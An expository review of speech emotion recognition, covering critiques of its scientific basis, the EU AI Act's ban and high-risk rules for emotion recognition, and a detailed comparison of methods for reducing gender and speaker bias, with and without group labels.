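In *On the Praxes and Politics of AI Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), Kang argues that SER has a more basic problem than its error rates, because it rests on weak assumptions about emotion. He explains why in the NYU Steinhardt interview. Scientists don't agree on whether an emotion is a feeling, a bodily response, a state of the brain or some combination. But machine learning needs a fixed set of labels, so developers have traditionally hired actors to perform a stereotype of each emotion. A few people's ideas about how anger sounds then become the standard by which a system judges everyone, including autistic people, who may express emotions differently.

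Developers have addressed some of these criticisms in their published work. The podcast corpus of Busso and colleagues doesn't depend on actors or single labels. Amazon described Halo's output as how a customer may sound to others, which doesn't require a theory of what the customer feels. Perceived emotion can be a legitimate target, and a model that predicts scores on a depression questionnaire can be checked against those scores without settling what emotion is.

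These answers work only if companies keep to the narrower claim, and even then a call-centre operator may lose a bonus because of the raters' prejudices, a problem that better recordings don't solve. Kang also points out that the benefits go mainly to managers, while the people being judged have little say. He would prefer companies not to use SER at all, or to offer it only as an optional feature for fun.

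### The law in the European Union

Some of Kang's doubts also appear in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Recital 44 cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned the sale and use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

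The Act covers voice because it defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's behaviour. Under Recital 18, software is recognising emotion if it infers from a raised voice that the speaker is angry, but not if it only detects the raised voice. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025), which are not binding, apply the ban to several familiar cases:

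- A call centre may not track its employees' anger from their voices, but it may track its customers' anger.
- Employers may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results don't reach human resources or affect the employee's job.
- The ban covers recruitment, so an employer may not infer a candidate's emotions from an interview recording.
- The medical exception doesn't allow an employer to monitor staff for burnout or depression.

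The guidelines also exclude emotion analysis of written text from the ban, because text is not biometric data. The ban might therefore not cover a product that transcribes a call and analyses only the words, even though text classifiers can wrongly label a dialect as anger.

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban, such as monitoring a call centre's customers, generally counts as high-risk under Annex III. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible biases, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated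 products such as medical devices.

Article 50 separately requires organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. A customer may therefore learn that software is analysing their tone well before the Act requires its developer to check whether it rates some voices more negatively than others. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

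## Trials of debiasing with known speaker groups

Developers who know which training clips come from women and which from men can use these labels to reduce differences in how a system treats the two groups, which researchers call debiasing. The methods described here use the labels only during training, so users of the finished system don't have to state their gender.

### Balancing the training data

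The simplest method, downsampling, discards clips until each emotion has equal numbers from women and men. Reweighting keeps all the clips but gives some of them more influence:

L = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>ℓ<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the system's error on clip i and w<sub>i</sub> is the clip's weight. If a corpus has 3,000 angry clips of men and 150 of women, a weight of 20 for each of the women's clips makes the two groups count equally.

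Both methods address bias that comes from base rates. In the earlier example, women had three happy training clips for every neutral one, so the system labelled 33% of their neutral clips happy. If each of the women's happy clips is given a third of the weight in training, the system applies the same threshold to everyone and mislabels only 16% of the women's neutral clips. It also recognises fewer of their happy clips, 84% instead of 94%.

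Reweighting doesn't add any information. When 150 clips carry as much weight as 3,000, the network may learn the peculiarities of the few speakers in them. Reweighting also doesn't correct the labels, so if raters labelled calm men as angry, the system will still learn that mistake.

### Penalising the gap and protecting the worst-off group

Developers can also add the difference between groups to the error that training minimises:

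L = L<sub>emotion</sub> + λ × gap

A larger λ puts more emphasis on equality. Recall changes only when a clip crosses the decision threshold, and a tiny adjustment to the network usually moves no clip across it. A gap measured in recall therefore usually gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the network. Pang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing average errors, which change smoothly. Their penalty is the square of the largest gap between women and men in any of three languages.

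Distributionally robust optimisation ignores the average and minimises the error of whichever group is worst off:

minimise max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>

Suppose 80% of the clips come from men, and the average error is 0.6 for men and 0.9 for women. Changing these errors to 0.5 and 1.0 would reduce the overall average from 0.66 to 0.60, so ordinary training would favour the change. Robust optimisation would not favour it, because it raises the women's error, which is already the higher of the two.

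A network can memorise a small group's clips, so its training error for that group can be low even if it fails on new speakers from the group. A group-adjusted version therefore adds C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's error, where n<sub>g</sub> is the number of clips in the group. With C = 20, this adds 0.32 for a group of 4,000 clips and 0.13 for a group of 25,000.

### Training against a gender classifier

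Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts the speaker's gender from the emotion network's internal representation. The emotion network minimises

L = L<sub>emotion</sub> − λL<sub>gender</sub>

Training adjusts the adversary to lower its error, L<sub>gender</sub>, and adjusts the emotion network to raise that error. Chien and Lee used the same idea to remove information about the raters' gender.

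If the representation contained no information about gender, the predictions would satisfy demographic parity. But this goal conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ between genders. If the training data has 20 angry men for every angry woman, guessing "man" for every angry clip is right 95% of the time. The second term then penalises the network for recognising anger. One solution is to give the adversary the correct emotion label, so that it benefits only from gender information the label doesn't already provide. This version is meant to achieve equalised odds.

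### Learning from a biased model's errors

A method called Learning from Failure trains two networks together. The first is deliberately biased towards easy patterns. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, its error is

(1 − p<sup>q</sup>) / q

With q at 0.7, this multiplies a clip's usual influence on training by p<sup>0.7</sup>, which is 0.93 when p is 0.9 and only 0.20 when p is 0.1. The network therefore learns mostly from clips it already gets right. The second network, which becomes the finished system, gives each clip the weight

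W = L<sub>biased</sub> / (L<sub>biased</sub> + L<sub>main</sub>)

Suppose the main network's error is 0.6 on each of two clips. If the biased network's error is 0.2 on the first and 1.8 on the second, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the second clip, which contradicts the easy pattern, has three times the influence of the first.

Learning from Failure doesn't use gender labels. It assumes that the biased pattern is easier to learn than the emotion. If that is wrong, it may instead emphasise clips that are ambiguous or mislabelled. One version of a related method, BLIND, uses gender labels to train a classifier to detect gender, and gives less weight to clips on which that classifier succeeds.

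### An early trial on arousal

Gorrostieta and colleagues tested a penalty and an adversary in 2019. They used 28,266 clips from an early version of MSP-Podcast and reduced the sound to telephone quality, because they were interested in call centres. Women supplied only 18% of the training clips but 67% of the test clips. The system predicted arousal, and its adversary received the correct label, simplified to low or high. The penalised system minimised

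L = −CCC + α(|r<sub>low,m</sub> − r<sub>low,f</sub>| + |r<sub>high,m</sub> − r<sub>high,f</sub>|)

where r is recall for low or high arousal in men (m) or women (f). Negative differences in the table mean worse results for women.

| Training | Overall CCC | Difference in CCC | Summed difference in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.684 | −0.234 | −0.067 |
| Penalty | 0.661 | −0.171 | −0.016 |
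| Adversary | 0.518 | 0.072 | 0.038 |

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly but left nearly three quarters of the gap in CCC. The improvement in recall looks larger, but opposite errors can cancel in that measure. The paper's formula also calculates recall with a hard threshold, with no smoothed version given, so it isn't clear how the penalty guided training.

Adversarial training eliminated women's disadvantage but probably made predictions worse for both groups. If the overall CCC were an average of the two groups' scores, weighted by their shares of the test clips, men's score would have fallen from about 0.84 to 0.47 and women's from 0.61 to 0.54. CCC doesn't average exactly this way, so these figures are approximate. The training was also unstable, and its results varied widely when only the random starting values changed.

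### Thirteen methods under controlled imbalance

Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 debiasing methods in *EMO-Debias*, using podcast speech from MSP-Podcast and acted speech from CREMA-D. They left the pre-trained WavLM and XLS-R networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each. They kept only clips in which one emotion received more than half of the raters' votes, but used each emotion's share of the votes as the labels.

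The team then created an imbalance in the training data by removing clips. With a ratio of 1:20, the podcast training set had 3,357 angry clips of men and 167 of women, while sadness had 2,051 clips of women and 102 of men. Men also dominated disgust, happiness and neutral speech, and women dominated fear, surprise and contempt. The imbalance did not extend to the test clips. For K emotions, the recall gap is

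gap = √((1/K) Σ<sub>e</sub> (TPR<sub>e,f</sub> − TPR<sub>e,m</sub>)²)

As the ratio went from 1:1 to 1:40, WavLM's recall gap without debiasing rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.10 to 0.31 on CREMA-D. *Emo-bias* had found only a correlation between the emotion mix and gender gaps. This experiment changed the mix deliberately, so it is much stronger evidence that the mix can cause gender gaps. The mix doesn't explain the whole gap, since some remained with balanced data. Macro-F1 on the podcasts hardly changed, at 0.41 and 0.42, so a developer who looked only at overall performance would have missed the wider gap.

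The next table compares seven training methods at a ratio of 1:20. Each cell gives macro-F1, then the recall gap. Higher macro-F1 and a smaller gap are better.

| Method | Podcasts, WavLM | Podcasts, XLS-R | CREMA-D, WavLM | CREMA-D, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.43 / 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 / 0.09 | 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.09 | 0.62 / 0.11 |
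| Reweighting | 0.37 / 0.08 | 0.36 / 0.07 | 0.65 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.14 |
| Group-adjusted robust optimisation | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.14 |
| Gap penalty | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
| Learning from Failure | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.66 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 0.25 |
| Adversary | 0.39 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.68 |

Downsampling and reweighting had the smallest recall gaps in all four settings. Reweighting is the better of the two on CREMA-D if accuracy matters, because it lowered F1 by at most 0.01. On the podcasts it lowered F1 by 0.05 to 0.06, more than a tenth of the score, though Lin and colleagues call this minimal. WavLM trained on balanced podcast data had the same recall gap of 0.08 and a higher F1 of 0.41, so reweighting evidently didn't make up for the missing recordings.

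Group-adjusted robust optimisation was also effective across both corpora and both networks. It narrowed the gap less than reweighting did on the podcasts, but never lowered F1 by more than 0.03. Lin and colleagues also recommend Learning from Failure, but the evidence for it is much weaker, since it changed the recall gap by no more than 0.01 in three of the four settings.

These rankings apply when some kinds of clips are severely scarce. Only two clips of sad men remained in one of the CREMA-D training sets. The methods may differ less when the imbalance is milder, as in a corpus with two women for every three men.

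### Did adversarial training really fail?

With WavLM, the adversary reduced the parity gap on the podcasts from 0.12 to 0.03, but the recall gap rose from 0.19 to 0.52. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing gender disrupted the relationships between emotions that occur together. The 1:20 imbalance could also explain the result, because at that ratio the speaker's gender can almost be predicted from the emotion alone. The adversary didn't receive the correct emotion label, so removing gender also worked against emotion recognition.

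Neither explanation accounts for the size of the gaps. On CREMA-D, the adversarial WavLM model had an overall F1 of 0.64, but its F1 gap between women and men was 0.66. Both figures can be right only if F1 was around 0.9 or higher for one gender, up from about 0.7 without debiasing. Adversarial training gives a network no new information about emotion, so an improvement of this size is implausible. An error in the code or the calculation is more likely, and the result shouldn't count as strong evidence against adversarial training until someone replicates it.

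### Levelling down

A method can narrow a gap by helping the worse-served group, harming the better-served one, or doing both. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for harming the better-served group without helping anyone else. They explain that it often results from requiring equality while maximising accuracy. Recall is equal whether it is 90% for every group or 50%. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups equalises recall with the least loss of accuracy, and this raises one group's recall and lowers the other's.

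Suppose half the clips of each gender are angry and half are calm. The system reduces each clip to an agitation score with a standard deviation of 1. Calm clips average 0, while angry clips average 2 for women and 1 for men, so men's anger is harder to detect. The developer can set a separate threshold for each gender.

| | Highest accuracy | Equal recall, highest accuracy | Men's recall raised to women's |
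|---|---|---|---|
| Women's angry clips found | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Men's angry clips found | 69% | 79% | 84% |
| Women's calm clips flagged | 16% | 11% | 16% |
| Men's calm clips flagged | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 76.6% | 76.0% | 75.6% |

The middle column has no recall gap between women and men, but the system misses 5 percentage points more of women's anger than before. Those extra misses don't help men, because their threshold is set separately. The only benefit over the last column is that overall accuracy is 0.4 percentage points higher.

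Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead, such as 80% recall. Their main example is cancer screening, where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. In SER the opposite may be true. Raising men's recall to 84% means flagging half of all calm men as angry, and a call-centre employee is unlikely to see that as an improvement. For such uses, a maximum false-alarm rate makes more sense. Changing the threshold cannot make men's anger as easy to detect as women's; that would take better recordings or a better model.

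Debiasing can also narrow the gap between groups by making recognition worse for all of them. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio with a fixed penalty and increased its weight, λ, from 0 to 10. With audio alone, the recall gap between genders fell from 11.3 to 3.9 points, but accuracy fell from 46% to 29%. Judging by the reported accuracy gaps, even the better-served gender must have ended up at about 30%, far below the roughly 44% that the worse-served gender had without the penalty.

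The team's preferred version starts with λ at zero and increases it only while the gap on a separate set of clips exceeds a target. It improved both accuracy, to 54%, and the recall gap, to 6.4 points. However, the accuracy gap grew from 3.1 to 4.4 points. The published results come from one random seed, and the audio-only scores for two different forms of the penalty are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

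Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that reporting only the gap hides levelling down. *EMO-Debias* gives no separate scores for women and men, but they can be roughly estimated. Reweighting, the most successful method in the benchmark, reduced WavLM's F1 gap on the podcasts from 0.13 to 0.09 and its overall F1 from 0.43 to 0.37. If both genders influenced the overall score equally, F1 for the worse-served gender fell from about 0.37 to 0.33. On CREMA-D, the same calculation gives a slight rise, from 0.59 to 0.60. Reweighting may therefore have harmed the group it was meant to help on the podcasts, but not on CREMA-D.

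### Removing gender without removing emotion

Pitch varies with both gender and emotion. In the earlier example, anger raised the woman's and the man's voices by 70 hertz each. A network can hide gender by discarding pitch, but it then loses that rise. It could instead use other features, such as the resonances of the vocal tract, to estimate the speaker's normal pitch and keep only the rise. Adversarial training permits both solutions, so the emotion loss has to favour the second. Lin and colleagues warn in their survey of speech fairness that suppressing gender cues can substantially reduce performance when those cues overlap with emotional pitch.

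Debiasing doesn't always make emotion recognition much worse. Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019), in *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*, used an adversary to remove gender information from models trained on four corpora. With audio alone, average recall for three levels of arousal changed by 3 points or less on each corpus. But on MSP-IMPROV, recall fell by 5 points for women and 1 point for men.

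They had also standardised the acoustic features for each speaker, which removes much of the difference between high and low voices, so the adversary had less left to remove. After adversarial training, a new classifier could still identify gender with an average recall of 55% to 57%, compared with 65% to 70% before training and 50% for guessing.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tried to separate information about voice and emotion instead of deleting the voice information. They added a small network, ORCA, to a frozen speech model. ORCA's three outputs learn to distinguish sentences, voices and speaking styles, and a penalty discourages them from using the same directions in the representation. Training gave equal weight to 24 synthetic voice profiles that combined gender, age and accent.

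With WavLM, ORCA reduced the gender gap in average recall on CREMA-D from 4.4 to 1.8 points, and the gap in valence CCC on MSP-Podcast from 0.07 to 0.03. Shamsaie and Modarressi state that no group got worse. They support this with word error rates, which improved for every accent, but they don't give separate emotion scores for women and men. Some of the benefit may come from balanced data, because the accent gap on their synthetic speech narrowed much less without it.

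### Other languages and other groups

A correction learnt in one language may not work in another. Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, trained emotion detectors on English podcasts and tested them on English and Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts. For anger, reweighting reduced their measure of unequal odds from 0.38 to 0.17 in English, but only from 0.46 to 0.42 in Mandarin. On the Mandarin clips, average recall fell from 58% to 50% for men, which is no better than guessing, and from 72% to 58% for women. This is another case where the gap narrowed but results got worse for both groups. However, a second table in the paper gives different figures for the same method.

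The team then trained an adversary on speech from both languages, which required gender labels for the Mandarin clips. Average recall for anger in Mandarin was then 68% for men, 10 points higher than with the original model, and 70% for women, a drop of less than 2 points. The measure of unequal odds fell only to 0.29, so the errors were still not fully balanced between men and women, although recall was nearly equal.

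It is harder to say why this worked. The training objective also includes a term that pulls clips of the same gender together across languages and pushes different genders apart, while the adversary is meant to make the genders indistinguishable. Upadhyay and colleagues report that a classifier identified gender correctly in only 36% of the angry clips, and they treat this as successful removal of gender information. But with two genders, reversing the classifier's answers would make them right 64% of the time.

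Nearly all of this evidence concerns gender, which the studies treat as having two categories. On CREMA-D, *CO-VADA* reports results by gender, race and age, but it doesn't use group labels in training. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) infers groups instead. ORCA did use age and accent labels, but Shamsaie and Modarressi tested its effect on emotion recognition only for gender. Their accent results measure how well the system distinguishes sentences and transcribes words, so they don't show whether ORCA would stop a system from mislabelling speech in an unfamiliar accent as angry.

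## Trials of debiasing without group labels

Developers often don't know which group a speaker belongs to. Few corpora include more than gender, and even that can be missing. D'Asaro and colleagues had to leave out 454 of MELD's 2,610 test clips because the actor's details were missing. Companies usually know even less about their users, and asking raises privacy concerns. In their survey of speech fairness, Lin and colleagues treat better reporting and corpus governance as prerequisites for technical progress. Several teams have tried to reduce bias without using group labels in training, but they still needed labels for their test clips to measure whether a gap had narrowed.

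### Guessing the speaker's group

In *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, Lin, Chou and Lee (2025) replace the missing labels with guesses, a method they call Implicit Demography Inference. One version runs a pre-trained gender classifier on every training clip. The other passes each clip through ECAPA-TDNN, a network trained to tell speakers apart, and uses k-means clustering to sort the resulting vectors into groups of similar voices, without using gender. K-means places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

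Downsampling, reweighting and two kinds of robust optimisation then use the guessed groups in place of real ones. Lin, Chou and Lee tested all of these on CREMA-D with a WavLM model, using training data with a 20 to 1 gender imbalance within each emotion. Each cell below gives macro-F1, then the recall gap between women and men. Without debiasing, macro-F1 was 0.651 and the recall gap was 0.278.

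| Training method | True gender labels | Guessed gender | 16 voice clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 0.598 / 0.094 | 0.580 / 0.137 | 0.561 / 0.201 |
| Reweighting | 0.646 / 0.171 | 0.647 / 0.197 | 0.642 / 0.237 |
| Robust optimisation | 0.627 / 0.199 | 0.632 / 0.229 | 0.639 / 0.228 |
| Group-adjusted robust optimisation | 0.621 / 0.185 | 0.631 / 0.229 | 0.638 / 0.223 |
| Average | 0.623 / 0.162 | 0.623 / 0.198 | 0.620 / 0.222 |

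With guessed gender, the recall gap and the parity gap both shrank by about 29% on average, and F1 fell by 4.4%. With the clusters, Lin, Chou and Lee report an improvement of more than 4.6% and a loss of under 3.6%. The 4.6% is a tiny fall in the parity gap, from 0.103 to 0.098. The recall gap shrank by 20%. The 3.6% is the loss in Hamming accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no decisions about each emotion, and F1 fell by 4.8%.

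Much of that loss comes from downsampling, which for each emotion cuts every cluster to the size of the smallest one and so discards a lot of speech when there are 16 clusters. The other three methods lost only 1.7% of F1 on average and still narrowed the recall gap by about 17%.

The guessed genders were right for 94.4% of clips, but they worked noticeably less well than true labels because the training data was imbalanced. One CREMA-D training set of this kind has 240 angry clips of men and 12 of women. If the classifier is wrong about 5.6% of each, it puts about 13 of the men's clips in the women's group, which then contains more clips of men than of women. Reweighting with these guesses gives the women's clips about 23% of the total influence on what the system learns about anger, instead of the half they would get with true labels.

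Reweighting by cluster can reduce gender imbalance even though nobody knows which clusters contain women. A cluster made up mostly of women's clips has few angry ones, so reweighting gives each angry clip more influence. If every cluster had the same mix of women and men, reweighting would leave the gender imbalance unchanged.

Lin, Chou and Lee tried 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 clusters and recommend 16, partly because it gave good fairness scores. A developer without gender labels couldn't choose the number this way, and so might get somewhat worse results than those published.

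They also checked race and age, with three groups for each. With 16 clusters, the recall gap shrank by 17% for race and 13% for age. The parity gap hardly changed, growing by 1.4% for race and shrinking by 0.6% for age. Reweighting was the exception, lowering it from 0.111 to 0.100 for race and from 0.090 to 0.079 for age. These results are encouraging because the clusters used no race or age information. But both measures combine all six emotions, so they don't show whether the system stopped attributing too much anger to African American speakers. CREMA-D also has only 91 actors, so each of the five test sets has about 18, divided among three groups.

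### Giving confident clips a different voice

*CO-VADA* changes the training data instead of guessing groups. It builds on the same assumption as Learning from Failure, that a network picks up biased patterns early because they are easy. The method has five steps:

1. Train an emotion classifier, but stop once its macro-F1 passes a modest threshold, such as 0.5.
2. Measure the classifier's error on every training clip.
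3. For each emotion, call the half with the lowest errors "bias-guiding" and the other half "bias-contrary".
4. Pair clips from the two halves at random, and use voice conversion to give the bias-guiding clip the voice of its partner.
5. Add the converted clips to the original data under their old emotion labels, and train a new classifier.

If most of the happy clips come from women, the early classifier should have high confidence on those clips and low confidence on the few from men. Conversion then produces happy speech in men's voices, provided it preserves the emotion.

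The team created the 20 to 1 gender imbalance in three corpora and compared the method with six others that don't use group labels. On CREMA-D, the recall gap between women and men fell from 0.278 to 0.233 and the parity gap from 0.103 to 0.082, while F1 stayed at 0.65. *CO-VADA* also reports the best balance of accuracy and fairness for race and age on this corpus. On MSP-Podcast, the method had the smallest recall gap of all, with an F1 slightly below the best. On MSP-IMPROV, reweighting with guessed groups did better on F1 and both gaps, and CO-VADA came second.

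Its lead on CREMA-D is also narrow. In the trial by Lin, Chou and Lee, which started from the same baseline, reweighting with 16 clusters had a recall gap of 0.237. Reweighting with true gender labels had a gap of 0.171, so neither method comes close to matching the result with labels.

Choosing clips by confidence contributes little. Converting randomly chosen pairs reduced the recall gap to 0.240, and choosing the pairs by confidence reduced it only slightly further, to 0.233. Changing the threshold in step 1 made a larger difference, moving the gap between 0.231 and 0.245. The training set described above may explain this. It has 102 happy clips of women and 5 of men, so even if all five clips of men land in the bias-contrary half, about nine in ten clips in that half are still of women. Conversion would then lower the ratio of women's clips to men's only from about 20:1 to about 13:1.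 Most of the benefit probably comes from training on each emotion in more voices.

The improvement also varied by emotion. The recall gap fell by about 0.05 for fear, disgust and neutral speech, but only from 0.277 to 0.270 for anger. The parity gap for anger rose slightly, from 0.097 to 0.104.

Differences of a few thousandths between methods may disappear when the models are retrained. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that set its starting point. In their smaller training set, the seed explained 85% of the variation in a gap between ethnic groups, compared with 8% for the design choice they were studying. Emotion recognition may be less sensitive to the seed, but the emotion trials should also report results across several seeds.

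### Fairness between individual speakers

A system can treat women and men equally on average and still consistently misjudge particular people. Chou and colleagues tried to reduce differences between speakers by adding a penalty to the training of a HuBERT-based system that predicts valence, arousal and dominance:

D = (2/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> |mean prediction for everyone − mean prediction for speaker i|

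Here k is the number of speakers. The penalty is zero if every speaker gets the same average score, so it is a form of demographic parity with one person per group.

For recordings without speaker names, the team used clusters in place of speakers. They used ECAPA-TDNN again, but with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself. HDBSCAN leaves outlying clips unassigned, so the team added each one to the cluster with the most similar centre. The table gives D between the real speakers in the MSP-Podcast test set, with scores scaled from −1 to 1.

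| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels | 0.172 | 0.250 | 0.190 |
| System without a penalty | 0.285 | 0.344 | 0.331 |
| Penalty between genders | 0.283 | 0.342 | 0.331 |
| Penalty between real speakers | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.226 |
| Penalty between clusters | 0.190 | 0.261 | 0.236 |

The clusters worked almost as well as the real identities, and the CCC, which measures agreement with the raters, fell by at most 0.01. The row for the raters' labels shows that zero would be the wrong target, because some podcast speakers really do sound more cheerful than others. Without a penalty, the system exaggerated these differences by two thirds for valence. The penalty brought them close to what listeners heard, but a stronger one could have erased real differences.

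Equalising the genders had almost no effect on bias between individual speakers. Equalising speakers raised the valence gap between women and men from 0.009 to 0.028, which is still small.

On IEMOCAP, the cluster penalty narrowed the differences between speakers for valence but widened them for arousal and dominance. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the clusters. On the podcasts, more than 80% of speakers each fell into a single cluster, while on IEMOCAP only about half of a speaker's clips shared one. They note that speaker vectors also carry information about emotion. A cluster might therefore group a speaker's angry clips together, and the penalty would then discourage the system from recognising anger. The IEMOCAP test also used the same ten speakers as the training data, so it provides little evidence about how the penalty affects new speakers.

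### When group and individual fairness conflict

Equalising groups can undermine individual fairness, the rule that similar clips should get similar results. In the earlier example of levelling down, men's recall matches women's only because men have a lower threshold, so a clip with an agitation score of 0.5 is labelled angry if the speaker is a man but calm if the speaker is a woman.

Chien and Lee (2024), in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, measured the conflict between the two kinds of fairness on IEMOCAP and the Mandarin corpus BIIC-Podcast. Their groups are male and female raters rather than speakers. They applied their earlier method, which trains an adversary to remove information about the raters' gender, to between 0% and 100% of the disputed clips. As this share rose, parity between the rater groups improved, but the consistency score, here based on the 20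 most similar clips, got worse, most sharply above 70%. Consistency changed by less than 4% on IEMOCAP but by up to about 20% on BIIC-Podcast.

They then sorted the disputed clips into quarters by how far apart the two rater groups were in the network's representation, and applied the method's distance penalty to one quarter at a time. The table compares the quarters with the smallest and largest distances. The best score is 0 for parity and 1 for consistency.

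| Corpus and emotion | Parity, smallest | Parity, largest | Consistency, smallest | Consistency, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP, anger | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| IEMOCAP, neutral | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.672 | 0.632 |
| BIIC-Podcast, anger | 0.354 | 0.282 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| BIIC-Podcast, neutral | 0.426 | 0.402 | 0.675 | 0.508 |

For neutral speech in BIIC-Podcast, parity improved by 0.024 but consistency worsened by 0.167. For anger in the same corpus, the gain in parity was larger than the loss in consistency. The two measures therefore conflict, but how much depends heavily on the emotion.

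Chien and Lee attribute the larger effect on BIIC-Podcast to its 89 raters, whose judgements vary more than those of IEMOCAP's six. The corpora also differ in language and in whether the speech is acted, so the number of raters is only one possible reason. Part of the decline in the consistency score may come from comparing each clip with different neighbours, because the score finds similar clips using the network's own representation, which debiasing changes.

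The result may also not hold for groups of speakers. In their tutorial, Chien and Lee report that a model debiased for the speakers' gender became substantially less fair with respect to the raters' gender, and vice versa.

*Only Subsets Matters* (2026) tries to improve both kinds of fairness in two stages. The first trains the system to reduce gender bias, which does require group labels. The second, a calibration step, adjusts the trained system's outputs to make them more consistent for similar clips. Most clips benefit from the combination, but a small subset remains hard to classify fairly. These clips have extreme or unusual emotion ratings and highly variable acoustics, and they come disproportionately from certain speakers. Those speakers are the most likely to be harmed by overgeneralisation, because the links between voice and emotion that hold for most people don't hold for them.

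### Do the clusters match social groups?

Clusters of ECAPA-TDNN vectors seem to correspond to gender. Lin, Chou and Lee plotted these vectors for one part of CREMA-D, and women and men separated clearly. The paper has no such plot for race or age. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could predict personal attributes from vectors that represent speakers. Gender was the easiest to predict, followed by age and then accent. On one data set, accent predictions were close to chance. If ECAPA-TDNN behaves similarly, its clusters will rarely correspond to accents.

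There is a theoretical reason to expect such limits. Locatello and colleagues found that no method can separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without assuming something about those factors, and Shamsaie and Modarressi cite this result to justify using labelled voices in ORCA. Clustering assumes that the groups that matter sound different from one another, and *CO-VADA* assumes that easy clips are biased. Both assumptions can fail. For example, a clip of shouted anger may be easy just because the anger is clear.

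Clusters are hard to interpret even when they help. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, object that a developer who finds a badly served cluster can't tell what kind of recordings to collect. Their alternative searches through combinations of readable attributes, some of which a program can measure, such as speaking rate, background noise and the length of the clip. For each combination S, it calculates

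divergence = accuracy on S − accuracy on all clips

From a result such as "women speaking fast", the developer can see what speech to record next. The team reports smaller disparities than with clustering, including in a test on IEMOCAP. However, the search can find groups defined by gender or accent only if somebody has labelled those traits, so the method doesn't fully solve the problem of missing labels.

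Matching speakers by social group may also matter less than it seems. In *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR*, Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026) adapted a speech recogniser by adding a learnt vector to its internal activity. Vectors learnt from people who sounded like the new speaker worked as well as, or better than, vectors from the speaker's own demographic group. The approach improved fairness across gender, age and dialect. Nobody has shown the same for emotion recognition, where a similar voice may help less because two people who sound alike can express anger differently.

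None of the label-free emotion trials tested accents. They also classified each clip separately, so they don't show whether debiasing would stop a false "anger" label from carrying over to the next turn of a conversation. Pang and colleagues debiased an audio language model, Qwen2-Audio, but their method relied on gender labels.

### Adapting to a new speaker

A system could also learn about each speaker during use. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024), in *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition*, gave a wav2vec 2.0 model one labelled example of each emotion from every new speaker. Before classifying a clip, the model compares it with these examples and adds information from the closest ones. In the table, a lower Gini coefficient means less inequality between speakers. FAU-AIBO contains speech by German children.

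| Corpus | Recall over all clips | Average recall per speaker | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO, 2 categories | 67.7% → 71.8% | 69.9% → 72.8% | 0.091 → 0.073 |
| FAU-AIBO, 5 categories | 44.3% → 45.2% | 40.6% → 42.8% | 0.160 → 0.106 |
| MSP-Podcast, 4 categories | 56.7% → 56.3% | 43.8% → 47.9% | 0.242 → 0.201 |

In the test with five categories, recall for the worst-served child rose from 5% to 19%. The podcast results need more caution because if a speaker had no sad clip, the model received silence instead, which could be a clue that sadness was an unlikely answer for that person. This may partly explain why giving the model only a neutral example reduced average recall on the podcasts to 36%, although a neutral example ought to show what someone's voice normally sounds like. In practice, users would also have to supply an example of their own anger, and an acted one might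 mislead the system.

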